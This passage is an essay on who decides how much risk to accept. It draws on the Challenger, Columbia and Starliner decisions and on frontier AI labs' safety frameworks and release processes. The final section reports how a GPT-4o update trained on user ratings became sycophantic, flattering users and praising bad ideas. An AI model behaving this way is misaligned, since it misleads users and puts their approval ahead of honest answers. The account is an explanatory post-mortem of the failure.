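p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M)

If missing deception is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the evaluator should report deception whenever the probability of deception is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. An evaluator who thinks deception is 30% likely would therefore report it in the first case but not the second, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

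The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave other people to act on them, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. On this view, the evaluator would report "30%" and the executives would compare the harms. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the figure is sound enough to report.

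The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that these choices can enter the data before anyone calculates a probability. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous, which favours public health, while leaving them out favours industry. Evaluators who sort a model's answers into honest and deceptive must likewise decide how to treat the doubtful ones.

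This shows that assessment and management are not fully separate, but how much they overlap varies. Evaluators can report the results both with and without the doubtful cases. If the estimated chance of harm moves only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200, neither decider changes course. The executives can also choose the ratio of M to F before the tests begin, so that the evaluators apply the executives' values instead of their own. The overlap matters more when estimates are very uncertain, as they are for catastrophe. One way of counting might put the risk at 1 in 300 and another at 1 in 3,000, and whoever sorted the doubtful answers would then have practically made the decision. Separating the two tasks still helps, because other people can then find that person's choice and challenge it.

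### Who may accept a risk for the public

Both deciders would be choosing for people who have no say. Koessler and colleagues note that a company necessarily accepts some level of risk when it decides on a large training run or a release. By releasing a model it might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Such a weapon could harm almost anyone, so if everyone affected had to consent, one person could block every release by refusing, and would then be deciding for everyone else.

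Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer estimates a model's risks and decides whether to accept them. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and separates estimating a risk from accepting it, much as the National Research Council advised. A developer first estimates how likely and how severe each large-scale risk is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical".

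The developer then compares the model with criteria it has already set for acceptable risk, usually a series of tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what the model can do and users may get round its safeguards. Setting the margin involves a value judgement about which mistakes to avoid, but the developer makes that judgement openly instead of hiding it in the test results.

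The developer may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Before putting a model on the market, the developer reports to the EU's AI Office, justifying its decision, stating when that justification would no longer hold, and saying whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information and recall models under the AI Act were to begin on 2 August 2026.

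The company still chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that developers must set their limits in advance, so they at least can't loosen them just before a launch. But developers have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, so most of the people bearing a risk can't find out how much risk the company has accepted for them.

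Capability tiers can also hide the judgement. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a weapon, without saying what chance of an attack it would tolerate. Koessler and colleagues prefer to start with risk thresholds, which state how likely a given harm may be, and derive the capability tiers from them. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on the capability tiers, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable and a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce low ones. The Oxford research group AIGI (2025) describes tiers based on expected harm, each with its own safeguards. A 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion of harm would fall in the same tier as $10 million of harm that is certain to happen, even though a government might be able to pay for a $10 million loss and not a $10 billion one.

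Executives have a reasonable case for deciding themselves whether to release a model. They can consult the people who built it, see what users would lose if the company withheld it, and act within days, while a regulator may take months to learn what the model does. Carmakers and drug companies legally expose the public to risks, and nobody expects a vote on each new car. Officials have biases too, because a regulator who permits a disaster will be blamed for it, but hardly anyone will notice the patients who would have benefited from a model that the regulator blocked. Executives, by contrast, answer to courts, customers and investors if they get it wrong.

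However, liability is a weaker check on very large harms. If the company in the example has $2 billion to lose, it can't pay for $10 billion of damage. Its own expected loss is $2 million, a fifth of the total expected loss, so the release looks worthwhile to its shareholders if the benefit exceeds $2 million. Carmakers also work within government safety standards, so the comparison with them supports letting executives decide within a limit more than letting them choose the limit.

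The case for letting government set the acceptable level of risk rests more on its authority to decide than on its knowledge. Voters can remove a government, and people who would bear the risk but never buy the product can lobby it or speak at its hearings. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of social theories of risk, cites Steve Rayner's view that risk, as a political matter, depends on trust, consent and who is liable. People may accept a danger from a body they trust and can hold to account, but reject an equal danger from a company that profits from it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator already sets them, treating a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

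Consent given through a government is imperfect too. Voters on the losing side haven't agreed to the risk, and people abroad may bear it without having had a vote. A government may want a powerful model for its own army, and officials often depend on companies for information. Weinberg reports the lawyer Harold Green's complaint that members of the public at reactor hearings knew less than the companies they opposed. Green also accused the regulator's staff of siding with the companies, though many companies thought the same staff painfully slow and strict.

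Governments nonetheless have the better claim to set the limit on harm to people outside the company, and companies have the better claim to decide what to do within that limit. Executives can refuse to release a model that the law allows, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a government sets no limit, the executives accept the risk by default. They may be the only people in a position to decide, but that doesn't mean the public has consented.

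The same distinction applies to a safety researcher who has the power to stop a release. A researcher who blocks a model because it exceeds a limit set by a government or the company is in much the same position as the sailor who stops the flights. A researcher who blocks it because the risk seems too high is acting like the second decider, and imposes a personal view of acceptable risk on everyone who wanted the model. It may still be wise to give the researcher that power, since the company can reverse a postponement more easily than a disaster and the researcher may have less to gain from the launch. But those are reasons to trust the researcher's caution, and they would apply equally to a cautious person who knew much less about the model.

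## Space shuttle launches as a test case

Space shuttle launches suggest that deference to expertise should not be confined to fast-moving operations. NASA scheduled launches well ahead and reviewed each one at several levels. It still lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, after managers overruled or put off engineers who were worried about the fault that destroyed the vehicle.

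### The Challenger teleconference

Two solid-fuel boosters, made by the contractor Morton Thiokol, helped lift each shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between a booster's segments and kept the hot gas inside. In 1985, after gas had eroded a backup ring, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which someone had to waive before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the senior officials in charge of the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. It also reconstructs what happened next almost hour by hour.

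On 27 January 1986, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected a very cold night and about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast that afternoon and were alarmed. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the booster O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more gas had leaked past them than on any other flight.

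In a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. A second call began three hours later, with more people and a set of charts. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that rubber hardens in the cold and would close the joint more slowly. He compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When the others asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

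NASA's managers challenged this. Mulloy said that the shuttle had flown 24 times without any temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing a new one on the eve of a launch. He warned that with such a limit, NASA might be unable to launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

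They talked for half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, explained their sketches and photographs again, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said that the company had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided the matter without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anybody on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, with seven people aboard.

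The managers were short of time that night only because they kept to the schedule. NASA had postponed the launch for wind a few hours earlier and could have postponed it again for cold. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Four key officials, including those in charge of the launch, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. One of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

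Hardy's remark meant that Thiokol had a stop authority in practice, since NASA would not have launched without the company's consent. But that authority belonged to Thiokol's managers, who had a customer to please. Boisjoly told the Commission that managers have every right to listen to an engineer and then decide for themselves, but he objected to having to prove that the launch was unsafe, when ordinary reviews required the engineers to prove that it was safe. Lund noticed the same reversal only days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he testified, and since nobody could prove that the seals would fail, he gave way.

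### Rules and incomplete data

The Commission blamed poor communication and bad management. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. She summarizes her argument in a later essay in *NASA Cultures*, writing that the people on the call automatically kept to the procedures of a formal launch review, which gave the engineers a secondary role and required them to support their concerns with numbers.

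According to Vaughan, engineers and managers had spent years getting used to damaged O-rings. The design did not allow for any erosion, but when it appeared, they inspected the damage, calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and based their next judgement on that one. A flight with erosion was often followed by one with little or none, so they thought they understood the problem. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Boisjoly's own team had helped to reach the conclusion he argued against that evening, and his main chart, reused unchanged from an earlier presentation, also set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

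The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. The Commission found that nobody had analysed the flight history carefully enough to judge the risk properly that night. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. Even he could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but he didn't understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the booster was qualified for.

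Vaughan's account makes it harder to blame a few reckless managers or to say what deferring to the experts would have meant. She writes that "deference to engineering expertise was missing" from both shuttle accidents. But an official looking for the experts' opinion a week before the Challenger launch would have read several inches of readiness documents, signed by Thiokol among others, that did not mention the O-ring problem.

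Experts also disagreed on the night itself. Hardy, an engineering manager, consulted several of his own advisers during the break, and they agreed with his reading of the data. When the director of the Marshall center asked about the matter at five the next morning, his staff told him that Thiokol recommended launching and that Marshall's most knowledgeable engineers agreed, so he could easily have believed that he was deferring to expertise.

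### Columbia and the missing photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. But the engineers who reviewed the launch films had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about getting the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted this as the first of three requests for images, and found at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

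Hale pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to a teaching case by NASA (2011). On the second day, before anyone had begun an analysis, managers had already indicated that the strike raised no safety issue and could wait until after the weekend. A team of NASA and contractor engineers studied it anyway and asked for images, but the managers refused. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

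Vaughan gives two reasons for the refusal. The engineers had not gone through the proper channels, and taking the pictures would have required turning the shuttle, which would have prolonged the mission and probably delayed a later launch. NASA had promised to launch an important part of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and its headquarters had sent employees a screensaver counting down to that date. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked about the foam mostly because it might hold up the next shuttle. She looked up the argument NASA had used to keep flying after an earlier foam strike, and emailed a colleague that it "was lousy then and still is".

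The engineers were in a worse position than Boisjoly because they had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged before they could get the pictures needed to find out. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, organizations that run dangerous operations should require proof that an operation is safe, and NASA had reversed that burden of proof.

Some of the experts also failed to recognize the danger to Columbia. On the second day, a contractor's specialist wrote that the piece of foam didn't look big enough to threaten the wing's leading edge, and the colleague responsible for those panels agreed. The engineers who studied the strike over the weekend estimated the foam's size and speed well. They then estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which its developers had tested on pieces of up to three cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times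 larger. The team running the model was new to the work and didn't ask its more experienced colleagues in California for help. A manager who simply accepted the experts' calculations might have been reassured.

The engineers did know that they needed to see the wing, and deferring to experts on that is easier to justify than deferring to them on whether the shuttle was safe. A photograph would not have committed NASA to any further action and would have taken little time from a 16-day flight. The best argument against taking one was that it would have been useless because the crew couldn't have done anything about a damaged wing. Managers made this argument to the board, but they had never studied whether the crew could have done something.

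### What the investigators took from HRO theory

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board consulted Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts, among others, and measured NASA against high-reliability organizations. It thought high-reliability theory was "extremely useful" for describing the culture NASA needed, though not entirely suitable for explaining the accident. The traits it singled out included the ability to centralize some decisions and decentralize others as the situation requires.

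NASA could defer to expertise up to a point. Central rules governed launches and flights, and when a problem came up that the rules didn't cover, specialists at Mission Control solved it among themselves. They did this so well that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board heard them described as one of the best groups of their kind. The team that studied the foam strike also worked in a decentralized way, and the board thought it had the right expertise. But its instructions were vague and it had little direct contact with the managers running the flight, so its doubts had no effect on them.

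NASA had assured the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings during Columbia's flight but said almost nothing. They relied on the shuttle programme for their information and much of their funding, and one official in Houston simultaneously represented the space center, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. Officers on an aircraft carrier back sailors who use their right to stop flights, but NASA had announced a similar right without providing that backing.

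The board looked for a remedy mainly in organizations that had separated technical decisions from budgets and deadlines. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Its leaders encourage minority opinions, and if nobody dissents, managers have to examine the issue critically themselves. The Navy also has a programme for keeping submarines from flooding, which it began after losing the Thresher in 1963. In that programme, a project manager can't relax a safety requirement without approval from the separate body responsible for that requirement.

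The board therefore recommended that NASA set up a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, that would be responsible for the technical requirements. It would set the standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

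Such a body would have changed the decisions that led up to both accidents. Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint for his own project. Three months before Columbia's flight, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster. The shuttle programme chose not to class this as an anomaly and instead asked for a study, due after the next launch. An independent authority might have insisted on an explanation before that launch. It would also have had many existing waivers to review. The programme had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

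Unlike authority on a flight deck, which shifts, the technical authority's powers would be permanent, even on days when its staff weren't the best-informed people. This arrangement suits slow decisions, because an organization with months to prepare can decide in advance which experts to trust and make sure they don't depend on the people they may have to stop.

How well the arrangement works depends on how independent the safety experts are. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but made it responsible mainly for policy, while the shuttle programme kept paying for much of its own safety oversight. The Columbia board found the same weakness 17 years later.

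### The third key

In 2002, before the Columbia accident, a task force on contracting out shuttle work suggested a simpler arrangement in which each launch would need three keys, held by NASA, the company operating the shuttle, and an independent safety organization. Any of them could stop a launch by refusing to turn its key. The Columbia board called the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent body should have the power to halt preparations for a flight and to step in after launch if something went wrong.

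The holder of the third key can stop a launch. This would have addressed a weakness in 1986, when NASA and Thiokol effectively each held a key and both wanted to meet the same schedule. But the holder must know when to refuse. Vaughan notes that nobody told NASA's safety staff about the Challenger teleconference, so a safety official with a third key would probably have approved the launch that morning without hesitation. The technical authority would be less likely to miss such a dispute, because anyone who wanted to waive a requirement would have to ask it first.

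The board cited launch failure rates to support independent checks. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organization free of cost and schedule pressures, verifies rockets for the US Air Force before launch. The board reported that 2.9% of these launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones, and attributed the low rate to the verification.

The comparison is weak evidence for that. The figures come from a briefing by the Aerospace Corporation, which had an interest in the result. The board did not report how many launches they cover, over what period or with which rockets. The Air Force may have used more established rockets than commercial customers did, or spent more on each one. Chance may also have played a part if there were few launches. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of 34 Air Force launches failed (2.9%) and seven of 48 commercial launches did (14.6%). If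 the two groups were equally reliable, a gap at least that large in the Air Force's favour would still appear about one time in twelve. Without the real counts, nobody can rule out something similar.

### Whether NASA could be a high-reliability organization

Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, argue that the board misread the research on high-reliability organizations and misapplied it, because NASA's human spaceflight programmes had never met that description and never could. They propose assessing NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

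Shuttle engineers had too little experience to develop the kind of expertise that a veteran deck officer has. An aircraft carrier's crew handles thousands of landings in a single deployment, but Challenger's last flight was only the 25th of the shuttle programme. Vaughan describes the shuttle as an experimental vehicle that had anomalies on every mission, although NASA had declared it operational after four flights. Boisjoly's inability to quantify his fears was a natural result of having so few flights to learn from.

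If NASA could not be a high-reliability organization, an AI developer that releases a new kind of model every few months is even less likely to be one. This objection weakens the inference from aircraft carriers to shuttles, but it doesn't make the board's remedy wrong. An independent technical authority doesn't require nearly complete knowledge, and it is most useful where knowledge is poor, because somebody then has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

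### Starliner's return without its crew

NASA faced a similar choice in 2024 and took the cautious option. Boeing's Starliner capsule was carrying two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. As it approached on 6 June, five of its 28 thrusters failed. Four recovered in time for the capsule to dock, Payload reported. The astronauts had planned to stay eight days. NASA and Boeing spent months firing the thrusters in orbit and testing others on the ground, according to Aerospace America, but could not establish the cause. That September NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

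In effect, NASA required proof that Starliner was safe for a crew, not proof that the thrusters would fail, and it did not get that proof. The decision was also easier than the ones in 1986 and 2003, because the astronauts could wait on the station and another company could bring them back. The longer stay was a burden on them, but Columbia's crew had no station to wait in. The empty capsule's return doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary, any more than the successful shuttle flights before Challenger showed that the O-rings were safe.

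The earlier decision to launch Starliner looks much worse. The capsule had had serious thruster problems on two flights without a crew. In February 2026 NASA published an independent investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the category it also uses for Challenger and Columbia. Nobody had been hurt, but NASA (2026) said it chose the classification because there had been potential for a significant accident. The investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant", and more than 30 launch attempts had led to schedule pressure and "decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

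Scientific American reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware. In remarks reported by The Space Review, he said witnesses had routinely told investigators that managers in the programme could succeed only if Starliner launched. Thiokol's managers had been in much the same position 38 years earlier. The pressure had returned even though NASA had read two long reports on how such pressure distorts judgement.

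### Obeying experts or requiring proof of safety

These cases show that rank and production pressure can do harm even when there is time to think. Managers had a night to consider Challenger's O-rings, after months of waivers, and two weeks to consider the foam that struck Columbia. It is less clear that they should have let their engineers decide.

Following the advice of Thiokol's engineers would have saved Challenger, but a manager would have had to know to trust them over Hardy and his advisers. On Columbia, the experts on the wing panels were among those who gave reassurance. A rule that those who want to launch must prove it safe would have worked in both cases without anyone having to pick the right expert. Mulloy could cite two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but they did not use a real joint, and the coldest test he knew of on the complete seal was at 40°F. Nobody could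 have shown that Columbia's wing was sound without looking at it.

Requiring proof also creates a difficulty, as Mulloy's complaint about April shows. The shuttle was never safe by ordinary standards, and a demand for complete proof would have grounded it permanently. The political scientist Todd La Porte, also writing in *NASA Cultures*, points out that NASA would fail in its mission if the shuttle never launched, just as it does when it has accidents. Whoever decides how much proof is enough therefore needs technical expertise and freedom from pressure to meet the launch schedule.

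The accidents are also a one-sided sample, because inquiries reconstruct the meetings that came before a disaster, not those where managers overruled a worried engineer and the shuttle returned safely. If engineers raised serious objections before many successful flights, deferring to them every time would have cancelled or delayed those flights. Without a count of such objections, the three cases can't show how often engineers are right when they want to stop. They give better support to Thiokol's modest request, in its first call, that NASA wait until the afternoon.

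## How frontier AI developers decide to train and release models

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, specialists assess how dangerous a new model is, and the company's leaders decide how to respond. Each company describes this process in a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

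### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

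OpenAI staff test the model and write one report on what it can do and another on how well the safeguards work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.

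The advisers therefore can't block a release, and under the framework they should keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This resembles the National Research Council's advice to separate estimating a risk from accepting it, but the separation is incomplete because the advisers must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which depends partly on how much risk one is willing to take. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident the company must be in its safeguards, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

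In September 2024, OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee an oversight committee that could delay a launch over safety concerns, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds allowed the release. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

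The committee has real authority to stop a launch, and its members don't manage the launch. But it learns about safety tests from briefings by the executives it oversees. It can't object to a problem that nobody tells it about, which was also true of NASA's safety staff before the Challenger launch.

The advisers also depend on the staff who do the testing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

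### Rules for training and internal use

Most of OpenAI's framework concerns release. A model at the High threshold needs strong security during development, but most of the safeguards against misuse are required only before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and until it has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development". Below the Critical threshold, OpenAI can generally start a training run without asking the Safety Advisory Group, though if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, it will pick a checkpoint to assess.

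The framework also covers important agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. The pause was an operational decision, but the company could take longer over restoring access.

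In September 2026 OpenAI proposed much stricter rules for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the run is safe enough, though OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration. A detailed account by the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists the proposed steps:

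1. The training team explains how it has trained the model to behave, isolated it from other systems and arranged to monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
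4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The vetoes resemble the three keys once proposed for shuttle launches, but two of the three named reviewers lead research and may want the run to go ahead. The dissent report could become a formality, which is how devil's advocates lost their effect in experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite. Requiring a reply makes that less likely. OpenAI also wants the Safety and Security Committee to have access to the documents. The senior leader in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in performance reviews. In September OpenAI was still putting these steps into practice. They cover only reinforcement learning, so a pretraining run could begin without them.

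Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) had begun working inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. This arrangement gives outsiders a better view of the evidence than a published report would.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic often revises its Responsible Scaling Policy, and lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current version (Anthropic, 2026). Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The chief executive therefore needed the officer's agreement, although the officer worked for the chief executive.

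Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and which was set up to choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and to approve the reviewers. It also promised the trust regular briefings. These changes let the trust inspect the company's reasoning but don't let it veto a model. An earlier critique, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, doubted that the trust would provide a meaningful check in practice. The power to approve reviewers answers part of that criticism, because although Anthropic still selects them, the trust can reject any who seem too likely to agree with the company.

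Google DeepMind leaves more of the decision to committees. Its staff watch for "alert thresholds", performance levels that suggest a model is near a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, they write a response plan, which goes for approval to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). A committee can combine knowledge that no single expert has, which is useful when there is time to deliberate. But outsiders will find it harder to tell who accepted a given risk when any of three committees could have approved the plan.

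In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews from releases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic has since changed its policy on this.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

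Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring its own safeguards. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Executives thus made the decision in advance, rather than partway through developing a model with competitors close behind.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

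Another reason Anthropic gave was that tests had turned out less clear-cut than it had hoped, and often couldn't show whether a model was over a threshold. It also said that some of the security planned for the highest levels might be impossible without government help. The new policy distinguishes what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

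The argument from competition has some force. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause protects the public for only that month, while the company that paused loses customers and influence. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is leading, so executives under pressure could conclude that it isn't.

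OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its policy partly because of what rivals might do during a pause.

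On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different views probably signed for different reasons, so the list is better evidence that they distrust Anthropic than that they agree it should have kept its old rule.

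Anthropic now puts more emphasis on rules that would bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. According to Axios, Anthropic justified not pausing in August with a 186-page report that concluded its most capable models required no pause if the company followed the report's safeguards.

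### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a slow decision that went wrong and a fast one that went fairly well in its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It described both in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

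Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities, behaviour and safety. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model.

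Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed sycophancy for some time, but the company's release process didn't test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

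In this slow decision, OpenAI deferred to users' measured preferences rather than to its own experts. Users know best which answers they like, but their approval was weak evidence about whether the training had gone too far, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of it. A test that relied less on approval, such as checking whether the model would contradict a user with a bad plan, would have been more informative.

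The testers were right that something was wrong, but that doesn't mean they should have had the final decision. Kahneman and Klein would want a longer record before trusting the testers' intuition, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had raised similar worries about updates that turned out well. But the testers had a good case for a delay. Customers already had a working version of GPT-4o, so waiting another week would have done them little harm, and OpenAI could have used the time to find out what the testers were reacting to.

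The fast decision followed the rollout, which started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and complaints, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

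This time OpenAI acted on what users and its own monitoring staff were seeing, without waiting for a full explanation. It could safely return to the old version, which still worked. Users' reactions influenced both decisions, but in the A/B test the company saw them mainly as totals and averages. After the launch, people posted whole conversations in which the chatbot had praised bad ideas, and anyone at the company could read them and see the problem.

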